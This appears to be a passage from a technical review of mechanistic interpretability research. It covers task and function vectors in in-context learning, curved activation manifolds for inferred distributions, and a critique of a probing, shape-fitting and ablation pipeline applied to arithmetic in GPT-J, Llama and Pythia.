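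In a decisive experiment, researchers would ask one open model both kinds of question about the same numbers, such as whether 57 is larger than 52 and whether the two are within 10 of each other. The numbers in each pair would differ by 1 to 50. Researchers would split each number's activation into its position along the best single direction and the remainder, swap each part separately, and test on pairs they hadn't used to find the direction. They would also replace each part with its average to test whether the model's answers depend on it.

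If the operation determines whether position is enough, position alone should control the "larger" questions at every gap, while the "within 10" questions should also depend on the remainder. If precision determines it, position should be enough for large gaps but not small ones in both kinds of question. The test should also include line breaks, because a model may use its feed-forward blocks to answer an explicit question about nearness and never use the rotation that Claude's attention heads perform. For those heads, researchers could replace the curve with its best straight line, recompute the attention scores, and check whether the model still breaks lines in the right place.

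## Tasks and distributions inferred from the prompt

So far, the question or the text has determined the task, and only the quantities in it varied. A model can also infer the task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it should answer "Yellow", although the prompt contains no instruction to name colours. If an activation records the inferred task, we can ask how many dimensions such activations fill and whether they lie on a flat surface.

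### One vector for one task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023) tested whether a single activation can replace the examples in a prompt. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and recorded the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the recorded one, which they call a task vector. The dummy query ensures that the vector doesn't contain the answer for corn.

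On 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, seven models kept about 80–90% of their accuracy when a vector replaced the examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, they reached only 10–20%. The vector can also override the examples. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list but the vector came from prompts about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

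Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from the outputs of attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In GPT-J, they added the average outputs of the ten most effective of the model's 448 heads and called the sum a function vector.

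With no examples in the prompt, adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through GPT-J raised the model's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models answer correctly when they see ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers a computation in later layers instead of pushing directly towards an answer.

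Finding one vector per task doesn't show that the vectors lie in a low-dimensional space, since forty unrelated tasks could have forty perpendicular vectors. Measuring the dimension of task space requires a large family of related tasks.

### The dimension of task space

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-instruct 30 tasks, each of which was to add a fixed number k, from 1 to 30. Each prompt contained five examples of adding the same k, followed by a new number to add it to. The new number gives no hint about k, so the model has to infer k from the examples.

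Three of the model's 1,024 attention heads carried most of this information. A function vector in which only these three heads varied with k gave 79% accuracy on prompts without examples, compared with 87% for the model on prompts with examples. In each head, six of a possible 29 dimensions held 97% of the variance in the average outputs for 30 tasks. Keeping only those six dimensions in each head lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%. Each head has its own six dimensions, so the three heads together could span up to 18 dimensions of the residual stream.

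Within these dimensions, Hu and colleagues found waves that repeat as k increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50. Smoothness alone could produce the two slowest waves, because k covers a range of only 30. It couldn't produce the period-2 wave, which alternates between odd and even k. This suggests that the model represents an inferred number much as it represents the numbers in an ordinary sum. In normal five-example prompts, replacing the three heads' outputs with averages over all k reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%, so the model doesn't depend on these heads alone.

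*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* reports a much higher dimension for 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. Patching a 73-dimensional subspace in Llama-3-8B restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost when the examples no longer followed a consistent rule. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions restored none of it.

This subspace probably doesn't represent only the task. The averages for 34 relations can span at most 34 dimensions, so more than half of the subspace's 73 dimensions must reflect differences within relations. This is because the method picks directions at layer 30 of 32 that vary with the first token of the correct answer. Patching these directions from an intact prompt with the same query could therefore supply the answer instead of the task. Repeating the experiment with a dummy query, which Hendel and colleagues used, would rule this out.

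### Adding tasks and adding examples

If task vectors combine like features in a sum, we should be able to build new tasks from old ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of words. For example, they built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy with ten examples of the combined task, with a vector extracted from such examples, and with a vector built by addition.

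| Task for the last item in the list | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Built by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

Addition sometimes worked better than the examples, but it almost completely failed for French. So addition combines only some tasks, even among those that split neatly into choosing a word and changing it.

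Examples of the same task add up more reliably. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a version of this idea. They extracted a vector vᵢ from each example by letting the final token attend only to that example and the query. They then fitted the vector for the whole prompt as

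v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

with one weight for each position in the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925, and the mean R² at least 0.875.

Some of this follows from the architecture, since an attention head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from each token. The finding that the same weights work across prompts is more informative. The heads also give more weight to examples that identify the task clearly. For instance, "apple → Apple" shows that the task is capitalising a word, while "Paris → Paris" could also be copying.

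### Tasks that one vector can't carry

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that additive task vectors can express only maps of rank one. A rank-one map sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so only the size of the output depends on the input. Reversing a list of three items requires a map of rank three. Real models can partly avoid this limit because a task vector can trigger a nonlinear procedure already present in later layers, such as finding an antonym.

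Xiong and colleagues also show why a fixed vector can't exactly replace the examples. An attention head's output u is a weighted average over tokens. Separating the examples from the other tokens gives

u = w·u′ + b,

where u′ is what the head would output if it couldn't see the examples, w is the share of attention left for the other tokens, and b is what the head reads from the examples. If 40% of the attention goes to the examples, w is 0.6. The examples therefore change the output by b − (1 − w)u′, which depends on the query.

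The method averages w and b over a few prompts for every head and layer, then applies the averages to new queries without examples. The table compares this method with single vectors in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | No examples | Eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Averaged w and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a word | 2% | 71% | 53% | 64% | 72% |
| Reverse a sequence | 0% | 48% | 6% | 6% | 52% |
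| Remove duplicates | 0% | 38% | 2% | 2% | 28% |
| School mathematics problems | 38% | 80% | 41% | 42% | 76% |

The single vectors may fail partly because of where researchers insert them and partly because they are fixed. Xiong and colleagues also change the activations of the query's content and of each new output token, which matters for tasks whose answers have several tokens. In Qwen3-4B, their method reversed 39% of sequences correctly, but only 8% when they restricted it to the fixed tokens of the prompt template. A fixed function vector also did much better in another model, Qwen3-8B, where it removed duplicates correctly in 57% of cases, compared with 77% for the model with examples.

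A fairer test would insert a separate fixed vector at each position. Xiong and colleagues tried b without w only at the template tokens, and accuracy on translation fell to zero. But an ordinary task vector reached 44% on translation in the same model, so that failure can't reflect a general limit on fixed vectors.

The success of averaged w and b isn't evidence for low dimension either. In Llama 3.1 8B, they contain about 132,000 numbers per position, while a task vector contains 4,096. These numbers might still vary along only a few dimensions across tasks.

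### Inferring a normal distribution

A prompt can also imply a continuous quantity that it never states. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (for example, 533, 460, 689, ...). The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so they could compare its probabilities for the next number directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely in mean and standard deviation.

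Sarfati and colleagues then recorded activations for means from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, and for spreads from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In a PCA plot, each set formed a smooth curve, and the two curves were roughly at right angles. Other Llama models and two other model families produced similar shapes.

The model also updates its estimates when the distribution changes. When the distribution's mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the model's predictions quickly followed. The spread of its predictions widened at first and took about 300 tokens to recover. An observer who assumed that one normal distribution had produced the whole list would estimate a mean of only 336 after 100 numbers from the new distribution. The model therefore seems to give recent numbers more weight.

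Sarfati and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to read the mean from the activations, with a separate weight vector for each of nine means. On held-out activations, it identified the correct mean 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last, compared with 11% for guessing. The weight vectors changed smoothly from one mean to the next. A probe fitted to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further from these values. The researchers conclude that many local probes can read the mean, but no single direction works over the whole range.

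Most of these probe results could also occur if the means lay on a straight line. Suppose that an activation contains the mean m and a constant. For each candidate k, the score

km − k²/2

is then a linear function of the activation, and the candidate closest to m has the highest score. Such a classifier separates all nine means, and its weights change smoothly with k. The transfer test has a similar problem, because a probe that separates 300 from 350 with a cut-off at 325 puts both 350 and 400 on the same side. The probes show that the mean is linearly readable in small steps, but the evidence for curvature has to come from the plots and from steering.

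In the main steering experiment, Sarfati and colleagues moved last-layer activations from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. When they steered along a straight line, the spread of the predictions was far above 100 by the time their mean reached 500. The spread stayed much closer to 100 when they followed a spline through the average activations for intermediate means. Steering with the probe weights gave a similar contrast, but the curved path kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

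These results suggest that the representation is linear over short distances but curved over the whole range. As with the weekday splines, part of the curve's advantage comes from how it is constructed, because it passes through averages that already produce a spread of about 100.

It is less obvious why the straight path fails, because a flat representation of normal distributions exists. For a mean μ and spread σ, the probability p of a number n satisfies

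log p(n) = (μ/σ²)·n − (1/(2σ²))·n² + constant.

Two coordinates, μ/σ² and 1/σ², are therefore enough to describe every normal distribution, so all of them fit on a plane. The midpoint on this plane between distributions with means of 300 and 700, each with a spread of 100, has a mean of exactly 500 and a spread of 100. The model's last step could decode such a plane, since it is linear apart from a normalisation, which could only narrow the spread. The extra spread probably arises because the model's predictions aren't exactly normal. For example, they may give too much probability to distant numbers, and steering in a straight line would magnify that error.

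Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the effects of the mean and the spread are additive. Starting from a mean of 500 and a spread of 100, they added the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread. The result didn't match the activations for the new mean and new spread together. This is evidence against treating the mean and the spread as independent features that add together, though they could still form one two-dimensional feature.

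The failure doesn't show that the surface is curved, because the same test fails on the plane above. Adding the shift from a mean of 500 to 700 and the shift from a spread of 100 to 50 gives a point there with a mean of 550 instead of 700.

An independent reproduction confirmed the curves, the difference between straight and curved steering, and the failure of addition. But interpolated and fitted probe weights agreed much less than Sarfati and colleagues had reported, even with their code. Sarfati and colleagues had also found that the probe weights filled more dimensions in later layers, but this pattern disappeared in the reproduction when the probes were trained with a different optimiser.

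The setting is artificial, with two known parameters that vary continuously and a token for every possible answer. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether similar surfaces exist for what models infer from ordinary text, where continuous quantities to vary are harder to identify.

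## Four separate claims tested on the same arithmetic data

The claim that a model uses a manifold for a concept combines four claims: the concept is readable from the activations, its values form a particular shape, the shape belongs to that concept and not to a related one, and the output depends on the shape. Most studies test one or two of them, each with its own models and prompts, so their results are hard to combine. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* tests all four on the same activations, recorded while GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B did two-digit addition and multiplication.

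One problem in the arithmetic data is 23 × 17 = 391. Written multiplication starts with 3 × 7 = 21, so the units partial product is 21, the units digit of the answer is 1 and the units carry is 2. The researchers defined 108 concepts of this kind and recorded activations at five layers, at the final "=" and only for problems the model answered correctly. They ran the analysis on the unchanged activations, on activations without the direction that directly raises the answer token's score, and on activations rescaled to length 1. There are 4,860 "cases", each a combination of model, task, layer, concept and version of the activations.

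### Reading the concept

The first stage groups the problems by the concept's value. When the concept is the answer's last digit, for example, 23 × 17 is grouped with the other problems whose answers end in 1. The stage then computes each group's centroid and finds the directions along which the centroids vary most. It shuffles the labels 1,000 times and keeps the leading directions along which the real centroids vary more than in 99% of the shuffles. These directions span the concept's probe subspace, and the concept counts as decodable if at least one direction is kept.

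On unchanged activations, 1,445 of 1,620 cases (89%) were decodable. Another 155 had too few problems to test, and only 20 failed the shuffle test. About 99% of the testable cases therefore passed, so this stage filters out very little. One reason is that all the concepts depend on the same digits. An activation that encoded only the two operands would still differ on average between large and small answers, so the size of the answer would count as decodable. The probe subspaces of two concepts overlapped more than random subspaces did for about 80% of concept pairs in addition and 90% in multiplication.

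The median probe subspace had nine dimensions out of 4,096. This is only weak evidence that the concepts are low-dimensional, because the centroids of ten digits can span at most nine dimensions.

### Comparing shapes by their evidence

The second stage fits seven candidate shapes inside the probe subspace. Each shape is a list of functions of the value v, and the model for an activation's coordinates z is

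z = W·φ(v) + noise,

where φ(v) contains the functions and a constant, and W holds adjustable weights. In the table, s is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and θ is 2πv/T for a period T. The last column counts the cases in which each shape had the most support, out of 1,457 with a fit.

| Shape | Functions | Most support |
|---|---|---|
| Line | s | 0 |
| Circle | cos θ, sin θ | 4 |
| Cubic curve (baseline) | s, s², s³ | 13 |
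| Open helix | s, cos θ, sin θ | 2 |
| Circle with a fixed drift in radius r | r cos θ, r sin θ, r | 0 |
| Torus | cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂ | 230 |
| Ribbon | s, cos θ, sin θ, s cos θ, s sin θ | 1,208 |

A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily as the value rises. A torus combines two circles with different periods, such as 10 and 5. In both cases, the values of a single concept form a curve, and the name refers to the surface the curve lies on.

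A shape with more functions can always fit more closely, so the researchers compare shapes by marginal likelihood, also called Bayesian evidence:

Z = ∫ p(data | W) p(W) dW.

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over all the weights that seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose one shape predicts that a centroid will fall within a range 1 unit wide, and another allows a range of 10 units. If the centroid falls inside both ranges, the first shape gave it ten times the probability density and gains ln 10, or 2.3 nats, over the second. The pipeline selects a shape only if it leads the cubic baseline by at least 5 nats, a factor of about 148. On the scale in Raftery (1996), *Approximate Bayes factors*, evidence becomes "very strong" at a factor of 150.

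That threshold is very low for a dataset of this size. With 8,000 problems, nine coordinates, and a standard deviation of 1 for both the noise and the prior weights, adding one cosine to a shape carries a penalty of about 4 nats per coordinate, or 37 in total, because the data narrow each new weight to a small part of its prior range. If the cosine reduces the mean squared error by 1% of the noise variance, the gain is 8,000 × 9 × 0.01/2 = 360 nats. Among the main arithmetic concepts, the median lead over the baseline in the best-supported comparisons was 10,866 nats.

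With so much data, a flexible shape will beat a simpler one that is even slightly wrong. The ribbon and the torus, which have the most functions, won all 338 comparisons in which the evidence clearly favoured one exact shape. The ribbon includes the line, the circle and the open helix as special cases, so the results are good evidence that those simpler shapes are not exact, but weaker evidence that the ribbon is the right shape. For the units digit of the answer, the ribbon won in GPT-J and Llama, although a repeating digit gives no obvious reason for a line. Counting its constant, the ribbon fits ten centroids with six weights per coordinate.

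Evidence measures how probable the data were before a shape was fitted, not how well the fitted shape predicts new data, as Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. A shape with a very broad prior can score badly and still predict well once the data have fixed its weights. The pipeline partly allows for this by giving its strictest grade only to shapes whose cross-validation error is at most 10% above that of the best alternative. But the cross-validation would be a harder test if it left out whole digits instead of just splitting the problems.

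### Removing the related concepts

The third stage tests whether a shape remains when related concepts are gone. Before the experiments, the researchers listed related concepts for 46 of the 108, mostly the quantities from which written arithmetic computes them. The list for the units digit of a product contains both operands, their units digits, the units partial product, the equal units column sum, and the units carry. The test removes the probe subspaces of all the listed concepts from the activations and fits the shapes again. If the selected shape leads the baseline by g before the removal and g′ after it, the verdict depends on

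Δ = g − g′.

The shape is "owned" if Δ is negative, meaning that its lead grew, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19%) were owned.

The units digit of a product was inherited in all 30 of its cases, which follows from the arithmetic. An answer ends in 1 when the units partial product is 1, 21 or 81, so the centroid for the digit 1 is a weighted average of the centroids for those three products. The same is true of every other digit, so the ten digit centroids lie in the flat subspace spanned by the partial-product centroids, and removing that subspace leaves no shape to fit.

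This would happen even if the model stored the last digit on its own circle. All problems with a partial product of 21 would sit at the same point on that circle, so the circle would also be part of the partial product's centroids, and the test would delete it. "Inherited" is therefore the expected result for any quantity that a single listed concept determines, whether or not the model stores that quantity separately.

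By the same reasoning, a digit of an operand should never own its shape, because the operand is on the digit's list and determines the digit. But in 33 of 298 such cases, the digit did own its shape. The test probably did not fully remove the operand's directions. Its first stage keeps only directions that beat the shuffles, and an operand with 100 values has far fewer problems per value than a digit with ten, so the test may miss weak directions for the operand that it detects for the digit.

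| Kind of concept | Shapes tested | Owned | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, minimum or difference of the operands | 252 | 43% | 10 |
| Sum of addition | 10 | 30% | 0 |
| Column total including the carry | 180 | 27% | 7 |
| Operand | 124 | 20% | 17 |
| Column total without the carry | 151 | 20% | 7 |
| Operand digit | 298 | 11% | 2 |
| Partial product | 98 | 5% | 3 |
| Answer digit | 129 | 0% | 0 |
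| Carry | 88 | 0% | 0 |

Quantities that written addition and multiplication never use have the highest share, so ownership does not reliably indicate the steps of a calculation.

The rule also favours "inherited" when the arithmetic can't settle the question. The part of the lead that depends on the data grows with the square of the coordinates. If the removal halved every coordinate without changing the shape, the lead would fall to about a quarter, and the verdict would be "inherited" although the whole shape survived. For the main concepts, the removal eliminated 85–89% of the variance on average. Moving the threshold hardly matters, since a margin of 5 nats would change only four verdicts, but a rule that tested whether the remaining shape still beat the baseline could give quite different results.

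An incomplete list of related concepts causes the opposite error. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* details one "owned" case, the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J's additions at layer 20. Removing its related concepts, the two digits, cut the variance by 70% but raised the ribbon's lead from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. The researchers interpret this as a code for the column total that the two digits don't account for.

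The sum a + b is not on that list, and it could produce the same shape. GPT-J's helix for the sum includes a circle with a period of 100. Raising the tens total by 1 raises the average sum by 10, which is a tenth of a turn on that circle. As the tens total goes from 0 to 18, the centroids would make 1.8 turns, close to the fitted ribbon's roughly two turns. Adding the sum to the list wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because the sum nearly determines the tens total and controlling for it would probably remove the shape in either case. A better test would compare problems such as 15 + 15 and 20 + 10, which have the same sum but tens totals of 2 and 3, so only a code for the tens total should separate them.

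The multiplication data have a similar problem. They include only pairs whose products are single tokens in all three models (3,023 pairs), so large values of one operand tend to occur with small values of the other. An activation that encoded only b would still have different averages for different values of a, but b is not on the list for a.

Earlier work had found that removing one concept often damages others. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use features correlated with a concept even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Projecting out the probe's direction then also removes part of the correlated features. In the ownership test, this could delete directions that belong to the concept being studied.

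Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, train separate probes to measure whether an intervention fully changes its target (completeness) and leaves other properties alone (selectivity). They tested this on BERT using sentences with subjects such as "the boy with the keys", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and removing a property was far less reliable than replacing its value with another. Similar probes could measure how much of the partial product remains after the removal and how much other information is lost.

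### Ablating the shape

The fourth stage mean-ablates the directions that the fitted shape occupies (at most five) at the "=", and does the same to five random subspaces of equal size. A case counts as causally active if ablating the shape's directions changes the right answer's score by at least 0.5 more than ablating the random subspaces does on average. A 0.5 drop in that score divides the odds of the right answer by about 1.65.

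On average, ablating the whole probe subspace lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and ablating only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7, or 61% as much. The share was 70% for addition in GPT-J but only 32% in Llama. For the main concepts, patching in values from another problem along the shape's directions had 60% as much effect on the score of that problem's answer as patching the whole probe subspace.

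It is less clear that the shape itself matters. If all directions in a nine-dimensional probe subspace had equal effects, any five would account for about 56% of the total effect. Comparing against random subspaces of the whole activation space is too weak a test of whether the shape matters, and it can't rule out the subspace illusion either. Ablating five random directions within the probe subspace, or the five with the most variance, would show whether the directions picked out by the fitted shape have more effect than others in that subspace.

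The units digit of the answer passed this stage on average in GPT-J (score change −0.78) and Pythia (−0.82), but not in Llama (−0.40). An inherited shape can therefore lie in directions that affect the output. Overall, 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited shapes were causally active, so ownership and causal use seem nearly unrelated.

### Reading the count of 46

Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests, about as few as strict thresholds alone would produce. In total, 419 cases received the strictest shape grade, 19% were owned and 42% were causally active. If these results were unrelated, about 33 cases would pass all four tests. The 46 cases are not independent, because the same concept appears at several layers and in three versions of the activations. They come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, only five of which passed in all three versions. Resampling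 whole concepts to account for this dependence gave a 95% interval of 13% to 25% for the owned share.

All the results come from one token and one prompt, which tells the model to output only a number. Probe results depend on the token and the layer, as Llama's weekday circles showed. Feucht and colleagues found that the number to be added reaches the final token around layer 15, shortly before layer 18 computes the sum. The pipeline examined Llama at layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28, so it missed the layers just after the sum is computed. For the main addition concepts, ablation had no effect at layers 4 and 8, probably because the operands hadn't yet reached the "=".

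### What to state about a manifold

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of a verb such as "encodes". A report of a manifold is easier to judge if it states:

- **Data:** the model, layers, token position and prompts, and how many examples of each value remain after filtering.
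- **Readability:** the number of dimensions, the maximum that the number of values allows, and accuracy on new examples compared with shuffled labels.
- **Shape:** every candidate, its number of adjustable weights, its lead over the runner-up, and its error on values left out of the fit.
- **Ownership:** which other concepts could produce the shape, including those computed from it, and whether the definitions alone decide the verdict.
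- **Use:** what the intervention changed, whether it tested sufficiency or necessity, and how it compared with other directions of similar variance.
- **Counts:** how many separate concepts and models lie behind the number of cases.
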